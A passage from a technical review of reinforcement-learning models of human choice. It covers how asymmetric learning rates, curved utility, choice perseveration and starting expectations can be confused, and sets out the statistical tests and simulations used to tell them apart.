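Although a slow learner's asymmetry barely shows in two successive outcomes, it can build up into a large difference over many plays. Suppose an option pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. At value V, a win raises the value by α+·(1 − V) and a loss lowers it by α−·V. The value stops drifting when the average rise equals the average fall:

p·α+·(1 − V) = (1 − p)·α−·V

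Solving for V gives

V = α+·p / (α+·p + α−·(1 − p))

With fixed learning rates, the value keeps fluctuating, but this is its average over a long series of plays. For a 50:50 option and learning rates of 0.4 for wins and 0.1 for losses, the average is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. An agent that learns four times as fast from wins as from losses therefore comes to value a 50% chance of winning 1 at about 0.8.

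The two rates affect the final average value only through their ratio, so rates of 0.04 and 0.01 lead to the same 0.8. Starting from 0, the slower agent's average value covers nine-tenths of that distance in about 90 plays, compared with 8 for the faster agent.

Unequal reward weights, unlike unequal learning rates, leave an option's long-run value linear in p, its chance of winning. A learner with equal learning rates that counts a win as g and a loss as −l ends up valuing the option at p·g − (1 − p)·l. With g = 1 and l = 2, options that win 25%, 50% and 75% of the time are worth −1.25, −0.5 and 0.25, so both gaps are 0.75. If wins pay 1 and losses 0, the learner with rates of 0.4 for wins and 0.1 for losses values the same options at 0.57, 0.80 and 0.92. The gaps are 0.23 and 0.12, so going from 25% to 50% raises the value nearly twice as much as going from 50% to 75%.

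An observer needs at least three options with different payoff probabilities to see the bend in the learned values. With only the 25% and 75% machines, the observer can estimate just one number from the agent's settled choices, β times the gap in value. A gap of 0.35 with a β of 5 gives the same number as a gap of 0.5 with a β of 3.5, so the asymmetric learner looks the same as an even-handed one that chooses a little more randomly. Many experiments use exactly one pair of payoff probabilities, so evidence about the learning rates has to come from how the agent responds to the order of outcomes, mostly while it is still learning.

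The long-run value has a name in statistics. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, prove that asymmetric updating converges to an expectile of the reward distribution. The mean of a distribution is the point at which the average excess above it equals the average shortfall below it. An expectile is the point at which they balance after one side has received extra weight:

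average excess above v = (1 + b) × average shortfall below v

In the learning model, 1 + b is α− / α+. Rates of 0.4 and 0.1 give b = −0.75. For a 50:50 chance of 1 or 0 and v = 0.8, the average excess is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the average shortfall is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A quarter of 0.4 is 0.1, so 0.8 is the expectile. (Bellini and colleagues write b as β, which has nothing to do with the inverse temperature.)

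The theorem covers any bounded reward distribution, provided the draws are independent and the learning rates shrink over time. They must shrink slowly enough for the agent to keep learning and fast enough for the noise to average out. With fixed rates and two outcomes, the long-run average of the agent's value estimate equals the expectile exactly. With more outcomes it is only close, because whether an outcome counts as a good or a bad surprise depends on the current estimate.

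The theorem connects the learning model to an older theory of choice. In 1991, the economist Faruk Gul proposed that people compare a gamble's outcomes with the gamble's overall value and give extra weight to outcomes that fall short of it. Bellini and colleagues show that Gul's formula yields an expectile too. *Reference Points and Learning* (Beggs, 2021) had already linked learning from reference points to a related class of preferences. An agent can therefore look averse to disappointment merely because it learned faster from bad surprises, even if it gives no outcome extra weight when it chooses.

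Bellini and colleagues also show how to measure b from a single indifference. Take a better outcome and a worse one, and a sure outcome whose utility lies halfway between them. Then find the probability P of the better outcome at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the sure outcome. The coefficient is

b = (2P − 1) / (1 − P)

An even-handed agent is indifferent at P = 0.5, so b = 0. The agent with α+ = 0.4 and α− = 0.1 is indifferent at P = 0.2, so b = (0.4 − 1) / 0.8 = −0.75. If its α− were twice its α+, it would be indifferent at P = 2/3, and b would be 1.

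### Asymmetric updating against curved utility

This measurement is difficult because it requires knowing which sure outcome is halfway in value. If the agent's utility is curved, 50 points may not be worth half as much as 100. Curved utility also makes an agent avoid or seek risk, so either curved utility or asymmetric learning could explain the same choices.

Unequal learning rates and unequal reward sizes can produce the same preferences over a whole set of choices. Suppose an agent whose α− is twice its α+ learns the value of gambles that pay 100 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its long-run value for such a gamble is 100p / (2 − p), or about 33 when p is 0.5. A second agent has equal learning rates but registers a payoff of r as 2r / (100 + r), so each extra unit of payoff adds less than the one before. In the long run, the two agents make the same choice between any of these gambles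 and any sure amount between 0 and 100. For example, both prefer the gamble to a sure 50 only if the chance of winning 100 is above about 67%.

Changing the worse outcome makes it possible to tell the two agents apart. If the choice is between a sure 75 and a gamble between 50 and 100, the asymmetric learner again needs a 67% chance of the better outcome, because 75 is halfway between the two and its threshold for a halfway point never changes. The agent with curved utility needs only 57%, because its curve is closer to a straight line at higher amounts. Bellini and colleagues list the constant threshold as a testable implication of their theory, since P should be the same whichever two outcomes the researcher uses.

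They also give a procedure that works when the observer knows nothing about the agent's utility. It uses three fair coin tosses and one further bet. For the agent with rates of 0.4 and 0.1 and straight utility, it would go as follows:

- A coin toss between 1 and 0 is worth a sure 0.8 to the agent.
- A coin toss between 1 and 0.8 is worth 0.96, and a coin toss between 0.8 and 0 is worth 0.64.
- The sure 0.8 lies exactly halfway between 0.64 and 0.96. Indifference between it and a bet on 0.96 or 0.64 occurs at P = 0.2, which again gives b = −0.75.

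With curved utility the amounts would differ, but the first would still lie halfway between the other two in utility. The procedure assumes that someone can find the agent's exact points of indifference. An agent that learns only from experience would have to play each gamble many times first, and its noisy choices would make all four answers less precise.

A single value of b could also come from an agent that learns the probabilities correctly and then distorts them. For gambles with two outcomes, this is equivalent to the expectile. At b = −0.75, the agent would treat a 50% chance of the better outcome as an 80% chance. Gambles with three outcomes could distinguish the two explanations in principle, but few experiments could detect the difference. For an equal chance of 0, 0.5 or 1, the expectile at b = −0.75 is 0.75, while an agent that applied the same distortion to its ranked outcomes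 would arrive at 0.78.

*Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain* (Niv, Edlund and colleagues, 2012) tested whether asymmetric updating or curved utility better explained people's choices. According to the review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, participants learned the values of stimuli that had equal average payoffs but different variances. Niv and colleagues fitted a standard learning model, a model with nonlinear utility and a model with separate learning rates. The model with separate rates fitted the choices best, and people who avoided risk more tended to have a larger α−. The researchers could also extract the learned values from prediction-error signals in brain scans of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in learning from reward. This supports the view that the asymmetry arises during learning.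 Choices alone could not have provided this evidence.

The ranking of model fits is less conclusive than it looks, because a utility model can fit best only if it includes the right curve. *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* tests a two-rate model against a set of utility curves, including S-shaped and inverse S-shaped ones. Its two-rate model fixes the starting value at 50, which removes one source of ambiguity but assumes that people begin with that expectation. Reviewers of *Valence biases in reinforcement learning shift across adolescence and modulate subsequent memory*, which used Niv and colleagues' task, asked for the subjective-utility model to be fitted as a competing account.

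*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* notes that earlier studies attributed asymmetric responses to separate learning rates while assuming that the agent registers rewards linearly. The paper's own model registers them nonlinearly. In a simulated task with certain and risky options, it produced a range of risk preferences without different learning rates. Someone who looked only at how often these agents took the risky option could have wrongly inferred that they had separate learning rates, α+ and α−.

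### Learning that fits neither description

Choosing between separate learning rates and curved utility assumes that one of them is roughly right. Both usually keep a linear update rule, in which a prediction error twice as large changes the estimated value twice as much, at least for errors of the same sign. *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes nonlinear inputs, such as a curved utility, from nonlinear updating, in which the change in value is not proportional to the prediction error.

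They searched for a rule without specifying its form in advance. In two studies, with 455 and 177 participants, people inspected 100 phones from a factory one at a time. After each phone, they reported how likely the next one was to work. An algorithm then looked for a simple equation that predicted the changes in these reports, choosing from a menu of linear and nonlinear terms. The basic learning model was on the menu, but the algorithm settled on a different rule in both studies. In the first it was

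change in Q = 0.11·r − 0.24·Q²

where Q is the reported probability and r is 1 for a working phone and 0 for a defective one. The equation explained 20% of the variance in the first study, compared with 14% for the basic model. In the second study the difference was smaller, at 20% against 17%.

Under this rule, someone who saw only working phones would settle at a Q of about 0.68 rather than 1. When their estimates were above 0.68, participants on average lowered them even after seeing a working phone, which no model with a positive α+ predicts.

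If a researcher fitted two learning rates to such a learner, the result would depend on the task. At a Q of 0.2, the equation moves the estimate 13% of the way up after a working phone and 5% of the way down after a defective one, so the learner looks optimistic. At a Q of 0.6, the figures are 6% and 14%, so the same learner looks pessimistic even though its rule hasn't changed. An experiment with mostly unrewarding options and one with mostly rewarding options could therefore show opposite biases in the same people.

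The phone task measured beliefs, and its participants did not win or lose anything when a phone worked or failed. LaFollette and colleagues then put the quadratic rule into existing models of more complicated tasks, including bandit tasks, and the modified models predicted behaviour better than the originals in eight of nine published datasets. The result is therefore unlikely to be just a quirk of how people report probabilities. But better predictions don't establish that people compute Q², and the search could only choose from the terms it was given.

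Ikwunne, Parham and Pulcu (2025) also question the linear rule. In *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, they combined simulations, reanalyses and a new experiment, and found that the learning rate varies nonlinearly with the prediction error. In a bandit task, a dependence on the size of the error could easily be mistaken for a dependence on its sign. If an option is valued at 0.75, a win of 1 produces an error of 0.25 and an outcome of 0 produces an error of −0.75. Negative errors are then three times as large as positive ones, and a model with only α+ and α− can represent the effect of size only as a difference between the two rates.

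An automated search over learning models also found an alternative to separate learning rates. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* used a language model to write and revise candidate models for 386 people, each of whom made 90 choices among three options. On participants held out from the search, the baseline two-rate model had a BIC of 76.1, while the models discovered when the search began without that baseline averaged 70.6, a better score. According to the paper, a good fit does not reliably show that a model's parameters are identifiable, so the search also simplifies models whose fitted parameters are too strongly correlated. Because some other equation describes these choices better than the two-rate model, the gap between the two-rate model's fitted α+ and α− may partly reflect whatever that equation captures.

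## Can a tendency to repeat choices look like learning more from gains?

An agent that tends to repeat its choices can look as if it learns more from gains than from losses, because it goes back to an option after a loss that should have discouraged it. Researchers call this tendency perseveration when it doesn't depend on the outcomes of earlier choices.

A tendency to repeat choices offers another explanation for why the agent chose A four times in a row, through one win and two losses. The asymmetric learner, with α+ = 0.4 and α− = 0.1, accounted for those choices better than the even-handed learner, with a single rate of 0.25. But suppose the even-handed learner also has a habit of repeating itself, so its choice rule adds a bonus of 1 to the log-odds of the option it chose last. The table gives the probability of each choice of A under all three models, with β = 5 as before.

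| Choice of A | Outcome just before | One rate | Two rates | One rate plus habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Second | win | 0.651 | 0.731 | 0.835 |
| Third | loss | 0.461 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Fourth | loss | 0.323 | 0.583 | 0.564 |
| All four (product) | | 0.048 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

The learner with the habit learns equally from wins and losses, yet it assigns the four choices a slightly higher probability than the asymmetric learner does. Both learners add one parameter to the basic model, so BIC would penalise them equally.

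### How a habit becomes a gap between learning rates

The agent's second choice shows how the confusion arises. Both options start with a value of 0.5, so with a learning rate of 0.25 and a β of 5, a win on A raises the log-odds of repeating A to 5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, and a loss lowers them to −0.625. The agent repeats A 65% of the time after a win and 35% after a loss. A habit that adds 0.3 to the log-odds in both cases raises them to 0.925 and −0.325, and the probabilities to 72% and 42%.

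The two-rate model has no term for the habit, so when it is fitted to these choices, the learning rates have to account for it. With β still at 5, the model produces log-odds of 0.925 after a win only if α+ is 0.37, and log-odds of −0.325 after a loss only if α− is 0.13. These values match the agent's second choices perfectly. They also make the agent seem to learn nearly three times as much from wins as from losses, although both of its true rates are 0.25. If the habit were worth 1, as in the table, α− would have to be −0.15. Because the model doesn't allow negative learning rates, the fit would stop at 0, and the agent would appear to learn nothing from losses.

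A habit can also look like confirmation bias. Suppose the same agent, with the habit worth 0.3, also sees B's outcome and updates B at the same rate. The confirmation-bias model reproduces its second choice exactly, for every combination of outcomes, with αCON = 0.31 and αDIS = 0.19. For example, if both options win, the even-handed agent raises both values equally, and only its habit favours A. The confirmation-bias model gets the same result by raising A to 0.655 and B to 0.595.

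A model that splits the learning rates only by the sign of the prediction error can't do this, because it would move A and B up by the same amount. Agents that learn equally from good and bad news but have a habit of repeating choices would therefore tend to produce the same ranking of models as the full-feedback data of Palminteri and colleagues, where that ranking seemed to rule out a general preference for good news.

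The two explanations begin to differ after more choices. A habit adds the same amount to the log-odds however well the agent knows the options, but a high α+ makes little difference once the agent values an option at nearly 1, because another win then produces almost no prediction error. Fitting a model that contains both mechanisms relies on differences like this to separate them.

### A model with both mechanisms

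The hybrid model keeps the two learning rates and adds a choice trace C for each option, which records how often and how recently the agent chose it. After each choice, the trace of the chosen option c rises towards 1 and that of the unchosen option u falls towards 0:

C(c) ← C(c) + τ·(1 − C(c))

C(u) ← C(u) + τ·(0 − C(u))

The choice rule then combines the traces with the values:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(V(A) − V(B)) − φ·(C(A) − C(B))))

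The parameter τ sets how quickly the traces change, and φ sets how strongly they influence choice. A positive φ makes the agent tend to repeat its choices (perseveration), and a negative φ makes it tend to switch.

With τ = 0.4 and traces that start at 0, three choices of A in a row raise its trace to 0.4, 0.64 and then 0.784. If φ is 1.5, the trace then adds 1.18 to the log-odds of choosing A again. Choosing B next lowers A's trace to 0.47 and raises B's to 0.4, so A still has the slightly larger bonus. With τ = 1, only the last choice counts, so a single choice of B would move the whole bonus to B. The four-choice example uses τ = 1 and φ = 1.

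The difference between a gradual habit and a one-choice habit matters for interpreting earlier results. In the comparison by Palminteri and colleagues, the perseveration model that did worse than the confirmation-bias model included only the most recent choice. If a habit builds up over several choices, such a model leaves part of it unexplained, and unequal learning rates can account for that part.

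Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether the hybrid model could distinguish unequal learning rates from a habit of repeating choices. They simulated learners with unequal rates and no habit, learners with equal rates and a habit (φ = 1.5), and learners with both unequal rates and a habit. Fitting the two-rate model to the learners with equal rates and a habit produced unequal rate estimates, as Katahira had shown in 2018. Fitting a model with one learning rate and a choice trace to the learners with unequal rates and no habit produced a false estimate of habit. The hybrid model avoided both errors.

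However, these simulated learners made 960 choices per session, while the people whose data the model was meant to explain made 96. Sugawara and Katahira also used 960 choices in their parameter recovery test, where the correlations between true and recovered values ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. Neither check shows how well the model works on sessions of 96 choices.

### What happened to the earlier findings

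Sugawara and Katahira then ran an online experiment with 143 people, using a task close to that of Palminteri and colleagues. Participants won or lost 10 points on each choice. In two sessions of 96 trials they saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose, and in two other sessions they saw the outcomes of both symbols.

The models without a choice trace reproduced the earlier findings that participants seemed to learn more from positive than from negative prediction errors with partial feedback, and seemed to have a confirmation bias with full feedback. When the hybrid model counted only the last choice, both biases shrank but remained significant. When it used a gradual trace, neither was significant (p = 0.59 and p = 0.36). With full feedback, the best-fitting model had a gradual trace and a single learning rate for all outcomes. With partial feedback, that model and the hybrid model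 fitted about equally well.

The hybrid model also changed the interpretation of Palminteri and colleagues' data. In the partial-feedback group, the difference between the learning rates was no longer significant (p rose from 0.03 to 0.88). In the full-feedback group, a smaller confirmation bias remained (p = 0.03). Sugawara and Katahira concluded that perseveration mainly governed choices in both groups, and the model comparison supports this. But each group had only 20 people, and one still showed a bias, so these data can't rule out some real asymmetry.

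The other dataset they reanalysed came from Niv and colleagues, whose 16 participants chose between sure and risky payoffs. In the hybrid model, the estimate of α− stayed above that of α+, and φ was close to 0. Sugawara and Katahira suggest that forced choices in that task may have weakened the influence of past choices. A tendency to repeat choices was also unlikely to have produced this asymmetry, since it makes α+ look too large and would hide a larger α−. However, the two-rate model did not fit the participants' choices significantly better than a one-rate model did.

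Palminteri (2023) later applied a hybrid model with a gradual trace to four studies, including his earlier one and the online experiment, in the meta-analysis *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*. Adding the trace significantly reduced the estimated confirmation bias, but the bias remained above zero across the experiments as a whole and in most of them individually. Palminteri concluded that the bias is a robust feature of human learning.

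### False asymmetry in the hybrid model

A bias that remains in the hybrid model is convincing only if the model finds no bias in agents that have none. Vidal-Perez and colleagues tested this with the same four studies, which contain ten experiments with 20 to 143 participants and 96 to 720 trials each.

They first fitted a model with a choice trace but only one learning rate to each participant's choices. They then used each person's fitted parameters to simulate 1,001 runs through the same task. The simulated agents had habits like the real participants' but learned equally from good and bad outcomes. Finally, they fitted the hybrid model to the simulated choices, using the priors from the earlier studies.

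One measure of confirmation bias was the difference αCON − αDIS, and the other was that difference divided by the sum of the two rates. For rates of 0.31 and 0.19, the measures are 0.12 and 0.24. The simulated agents should have scored 0 on both. Fitting the hybrid model produced a significant false bias in nine of the ten experiments on the first measure and in all ten on the second. The fits also underestimated φ, so part of the habit was counted as learning.

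When Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated agents with a confirmation bias but no habit, the hybrid model did not produce the reverse error, a false sign of habit.

Part of the error came from the prior on φ, a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For the full-feedback experiment of Palminteri and colleagues, fitting the model with one learning rate and no priors gives an average φ of 2.43, which is 19 times less likely under the prior than a φ of 0. Fitting with the prior therefore tends to give a smaller φ, and a larger gap between the learning rates can then account for the remaining repetition.

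Vidal-Perez and colleagues measured this effect by simulating choices from the hybrid model and refitting the model to them. With the priors, the fit underestimated φ by 0.29 on average and overestimated the confirmation bias by 0.031. With maximum likelihood, which uses no priors, it underestimated φ by 0.13 and the bias by 0.013, but its fits still showed a small false bias in the even-handed repeaters.

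The prior may also explain a disagreement about the online experiment. With full feedback, the hybrid fit by Vidal-Perez and colleagues showed a significant confirmation bias, but Sugawara and Katahira had found none. Sugawara and Katahira report a wider prior for φ, with a variance of 5, under which a φ of 0 is only 1.8 times as plausible as 2.43. Their model also had four learning rates, while the hybrid model had two.

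### How many choices it takes

Maximum likelihood is only guaranteed to give unbiased estimates as the number of observations becomes very large. To find out how many observations are needed, Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated agents that learn equally from gains and losses but tend to repeat their choices. The agents did the full-feedback task in sessions of 96 trials. The researchers varied the number of sessions per dataset from 1 to 100 and generated 4,000 datasets for each number.

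Fitting the hybrid model produced a significant false bias until the datasets reached about 7,000 trials, or about 100,000 with priors. The experiments usually have around 200 to 400 trials per person.

The false bias arose because the fit underestimated αDIS more than αCON. Accurate estimates of αCON took more than about 600 trials, while those of αDIS took about 9,000. A few hundred trials are therefore too few to compare the two rates accurately, even when the estimate of the larger one looks stable.

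With 4,000 simulated datasets, even a tiny average error is statistically significant, so 7,000 isn't the number of trials needed to make the error harmless. The false bias had shrunk rapidly long before that point. The number of trials an experiment needs depends on the size of the asymmetry it is meant to detect.

Showing that participants do not tend to repeat their choices on average does not rule out the problem. In the simulations, a positive φ produced a strong false confirmation bias, while an equally negative φ produced a much weaker bias in the opposite direction. Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore simulated a population whose φ ranged from −10 to 8, with an average of −1, which is a slight tendency to switch. Fitting the hybrid model to these agents still gave an average confirmation bias of 0.04.

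### A test against even-handed repeaters

Since the hybrid model finds some bias even where there is none, comparing its estimate with zero is misleading. Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose comparing it with the bias that the same model would report if the participants were even-handed repeaters. Their bootstrap test works as follows:

1. Fit each participant's choices by maximum likelihood with a choice trace and a single learning rate.
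2. Use each participant's fitted parameters to simulate 1,001 runs through the same task.
3. Fit the hybrid model to every simulated run and record the difference between its two learning rates.
4. Put all of these differences into one pool. An experiment with 20 participants gives 20,020.
5. Draw as many differences from the pool as there were participants and take their average. Repeat this 10,000 times.
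6. Fit the hybrid model to the real choices and take the average difference. The p-value is the share of the 10,000 simulated averages that are at least as large.

The table shows in how many of the ten experiments each method found a significant confirmation bias.

| Method | Difference between the rates | Difference divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation-bias model without a choice trace | 10 | 10 |
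| Hybrid model with priors | 6 | 8 |
| Hybrid model with the bootstrap test | 5 | 4 |

Only three experiments passed the bootstrap test on both measures: the first experiment of Lefebvre and colleagues, the full-feedback experiment of Palminteri and colleagues, and one of the four by Chambon and colleagues. The online experiment had by far the largest sample, with 143 participants, but it did not pass on either measure in either feedback condition.

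The test can also strengthen a result. In Lefebvre and colleagues' second experiment, the difference between the rates was not significantly above zero, but it was significantly larger than the simulated repeaters would have produced. This could happen if fitting error in that experiment tended to push the estimated difference below zero.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues also combined the simulated distributions from all ten experiments. The average bias was about 0.1, well above what people who learn equally from gains and losses but tend to repeat choices would have produced (p < 0.001 on both measures). They conclude that some of the asymmetry is real, though less widespread than earlier analyses had suggested. An experiment with 20 or 30 people can easily miss a bias of that size, so the experiments that found no significant bias on their own are not strong evidence that their participants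 learned equally from gains and losses.

The test correctly gave no significant result on simulated agents that learn equally from gains and losses but tend to repeat choices. It failed this check when the fits used priors. A significant result rules out only the combination of equal learning rates and this kind of choice trace, so some other process that encourages repetition could still be responsible.

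Vidal-Perez and colleagues first posted the paper in September 2025. They list it as a preprint, and it has apparently not yet appeared in a journal. A second version has a new subtitle and reaches the same main conclusions.

### What this means for comparing individuals

The bootstrap test applies to the average of a group and does not produce a corrected estimate for each participant. Vidal-Perez and colleagues say the field still needs a way to get one. This gap affects studies that relate learning rates to age, political views or mental illness.

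Suzuki and colleagues reported in 2023 that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned less from negative outcomes, and that people with problem gambling learned more from rewards. Vidal-Perez and colleagues ask what would happen if people with obsessive-compulsive disorder instead learned normally but had stronger habits. A hybrid model would attribute part of the extra repetition to the learning rates, so they would appear to learn less from negative outcomes than other people do.

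Differences in β can have a similar effect, because the size of the false bias also depends on how noisy the choices are. Two agents that learn equally from gains and losses could therefore get different asymmetry estimates just because one follows its values more strictly.

### Behavioural signs of asymmetry

Some researchers have looked for patterns in choices that only unequal learning rates would produce. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* proposed three such patterns. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated each one with agents that learn at different rates from gains and losses, and with agents that learn equally from both but tend to repeat their choices.

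One sign of learning more from gains is a stronger preference between two options that pay equally often. An early win on one of them counts for more than the losses that follow, so the agent stays with it. Agents that learned equally from gains and losses but tended to repeat their choices also developed this stronger preference. This weakens a result from Lefebvre and colleagues, whose two-rate group favoured one of two equally poor symbols more strongly than the one-rate model predicted. That model didn't include a tendency to repeat choices, so its failure doesn't show that unequal learning rates are needed.

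Asymmetric learners are also slow to switch when the better option becomes the worse one, because they give too little weight to the new losses. A tendency to repeat choices slowed the simulated agents in a similar way.

The remaining sign is a preference for a risky option that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability over a safe one that always pays 0. A strong confirmation bias produces this preference, while a habit makes an agent prefer the safe option, so choosing the risky option more often can count against perseveration as the explanation. In the simulations, though, the preference for risk only appeared when the bias was larger than the typical value of about 0.1. With a smaller bias the agents preferred the safe option, and adding a habit could hide even a large bias. An agent might also choose the risky option because it likes risk.

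Katahira's regression test, which looks for an interaction between two successive rewards, also gave false positives. He had validated it only for agents with a positive φ, in a task where the better option changes several times. Vidal-Perez and colleagues confirmed that it works under those conditions, but found that agents with a negative φ in the same task produced the interaction that should indicate a larger α+. In an ordinary task with options rewarded 25% and 75% of the time, even-handed agents produced that interaction at every φ from −3 to 3.

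The test's algebra compares sequences that differ only in the last two outcomes. A regression on real choices combines trials with different earlier histories, which may be why an interaction can appear even when the learning rates are equal.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a new task with four options in which, according to their simulations, a habit alone would not create a preference.

### The case for a real asymmetry

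The strongest evidence that people really do learn unequally from gains and losses is the average bias that remained across the ten experiments in the bootstrap test. Other arguments depend more on interpretation.

Chambon and colleagues found the asymmetry after free choices but not after forced ones. This could reflect a bias towards outcomes that support one's own decisions, but a habit could produce the same pattern if only free choices leave a trace, as Vidal-Perez and colleagues assume in their version of the hybrid model. The agent would then tend to repeat free choices whatever their outcomes, and fitting a model without a trace would give unequal learning rates after those choices only.

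Humans and other animals repeat their choices more often than standard learning models predict. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* emphasises that the asymmetry in learning rates is consistent across contexts and species, but this consistency is strong evidence of learning more from gains only if the fitted models allowed for a habit that builds up gradually.

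Some researchers favour perseveration as an explanation because it is simpler. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* argues that a tendency to repeat actions, regardless of outcome or situation, may explain some repetition more simply than a confirmation bias does. This is plausible for a habit that depends only on the last action. A gradual choice trace is more complex than a confirmation bias, since it needs two parameters, τ and φ, whereas splitting one learning rate into two adds only one.

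Another approach is to ask which mechanism would be more useful to the agent. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2025, PNAS) simulated the evolution of populations of 1,000 agents, each a hybrid model with its own α+, α−, β, τ and φ. According to the 2024 preprint, every agent made 160 choices between options that paid +1 or −1. The 5% that chose the better option least often died out, and the 5% that chose it most often left two copies of themselves. Hoxha and colleagues recorded the population's average parameters after 200 generations, and repeated this 100 times for each environment.

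The table shows how often the populations evolved each tendency in some of these environments. The percentages in the first column are the chances of a win on the two options.

| Environment | α+ larger than α− | Tendency to repeat (φ above 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (5% and 95%) | 100% | 84% |
| Difficult (45% and 55%) | 100% | 0% |
| Rich (45% and 95%) | 36% | 80% |
| Long (80 trials per pair, 25% and 75%) | 100% | 100% |
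| Better option changes 7 times, at fixed intervals | 96% | 0% |
| Better option changes 31 times, at fixed intervals | 0% | 0% |

A larger α+ was useful in most of the stable environments because it kept the value of a good option high through occasional bad luck. The exceptions were environments where losses carried more information. When wins are common, a rare loss helps show which option is worse. When the better option changes every five trials, a loss often means that it has just changed.

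A habit of repeating choices can also protect an agent from overreacting to bad luck, but only after the agent has found the better option. Before that, the habit may keep the agent choosing the worse one. The simulated agents therefore evolved the habit mostly in tasks that were easy, rich in rewards or long. Whenever the better option could change, they evolved a tendency to switch instead.

Hoxha and colleagues also varied the traits that agents started with in a stable environment, where options paid off 25% and 75% of the time. When all agents started with a strong habit and equal learning rates, a larger α+ evolved in all 100 runs and the habit weakened. When they started with a larger α+ and no habit, α+ stayed larger in every run and a habit never evolved. They add that neural networks trained on bandit tasks with stable payoffs have also developed a positivity bias.

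These simulations show that a larger α+ would often be an advantage, which makes it more plausible in animals, or in any agent that selection or training has shaped for such tasks. They can't show that a particular agent has one. In at least one case, they also make the wrong prediction about repeating choices. The simulated agents never evolved a tendency to repeat choices in environments where the better option changed from time to time. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* used a task of this kind, and only models that included both reward seeking and a tendency to repeat choices could reproduce the behaviour of the mice.

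The mouse study also has evidence for the habit beyond the mice's choices. Activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked the model's perseverative drive before the animal moved, and did so even among trials that ended in the same choice. When the researchers silenced the region, the mice responded more slowly and chose more randomly. According to the paper, the benefit of perseveration to an animal is unclear, but a widely held view is that switching takes physical or mental effort. Switching took no effort for the simulated agents of Hoxha and colleagues.

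## What else can make an even-handed learner look biased?

An agent with equal learning rates and no habit of repeating its choices can still seem to learn unequally from gains and losses. The cause may be its initial expectations, which options it went on to try, or how much it remembers. In some environments, even an agent that values every reward at its actual amount will choose as if losses counted extra.

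### Starting expectations

An even-handed learner can look biased if the observer is wrong about the values it started with. Suppose two options each give a reward of 1 or 0, and an agent has a single learning rate of 0.25. If it starts from a value of 1, a first win changes nothing and a first loss lowers the option's value by 0.25. An observer who assumes a starting value of 0.5 expects a prediction error of 0.5 in either direction, so to reproduce these updates they must infer a learning rate of 0 for positive errors (α+) and 0.5 for negative errors (α−). If the agent starts from 0 instead, the same observer infers an α+ of 0.5 and an α− of 0. Data from later choices make the estimates less extreme but may not remove the error.

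Ni, Sun and Li (2023), in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, measured this error by simulating 1,050 datasets with known learning rates and starting values. When they fixed the starting value at 0.5 in the fit, a lower true value inflated the estimate of α+ and a higher one inflated the estimate of α−, which could reverse the apparent direction of the asymmetry. When they estimated the starting value as well, they recovered the learning rates.

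Ni and colleagues then fitted both versions to people's choices. In one experiment, 27 people chose between options with stable odds, for 32 trials per pair. In another, 29 people made 100 choices per condition while the odds drifted. They coded a gain of 10 points as 1 and a loss of 10 points as −1.

| Condition | Learning rates, start fixed at the midpoint | Learning rates, start estimated | Average estimated start (possible range) |
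|---|---|---|---|
| Gains, stable odds | No significant difference | α− larger | 0.17 (0 to 1) |
| Losses, stable odds | No significant difference | α− larger | −0.82 (−1 to 0) |
| Gains, drifting odds | No significant difference | α− larger | 0.01 (0 to 1) |
| Losses, drifting odds | Significant difference | α− larger | −0.71 (−1 to 0) |
| Gains and losses, drifting odds | Significant difference | α− larger | −0.91 (−1 to 1) |

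The model with an estimated starting expectation and two learning rates fitted best in both experiments. The participants were pessimists who learned more from bad surprises, the opposite of the usual finding. Fixing the starting expectation at the midpoint would have partly hidden this pattern, because a pessimistic start inflates α+, the learning rate for good surprises.

The pessimism may not be real, though. An agent whose value estimates start at the bottom of the range tends to stay with the first option that yields a gain, since no later loss can take that option's value below that of an untried one. A habit of repeating choices would produce much the same pattern, and none of the four models that Ni and colleagues compared includes such a habit. The starting value is also hard to separate from the loss-aversion weight. In the condition with both gains and losses, a starting value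 of −0.91 predicts the same choices as a starting value of 0 with losses weighted at about 5% of gains.

Researchers can reduce the problem by telling participants the odds or by having them try every option before the real choices begin. Running more trials is less reliable, because a starting value fades only for options the agent plays, and the starting value helps determine which options it plays.

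### Sampling

An agent that sees only the outcomes of its own choices learns little about options it avoids. This can make it better at choosing between gains than between losses, even with one learning rate and a neutral start.

The value learning task that Raymond and O'Brien used in 2009 shows how an even-handed learner can look biased. In the win pair, the better option wins 80% of the time and the poorer one 20%. In the loss pair, the better option loses 20% of the time and the poorer one 80%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the options are worth 0.8 and 0.2 in the win pair, and −0.2 and −0.8 in the loss pair, so the true gap is 0.6 in both.

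Suppose the agent starts with estimates of 0, expecting neither a gain nor a loss. In the win pair, both options are better than it expected. Once the better option has won a few times, the agent's estimate for it is well above 0, so the agent keeps choosing it and rarely tries the other. Its estimate for the poorer option therefore stays near 0 instead of rising to 0.2. This error is helpful because it makes the gap between the options seem larger than it is.

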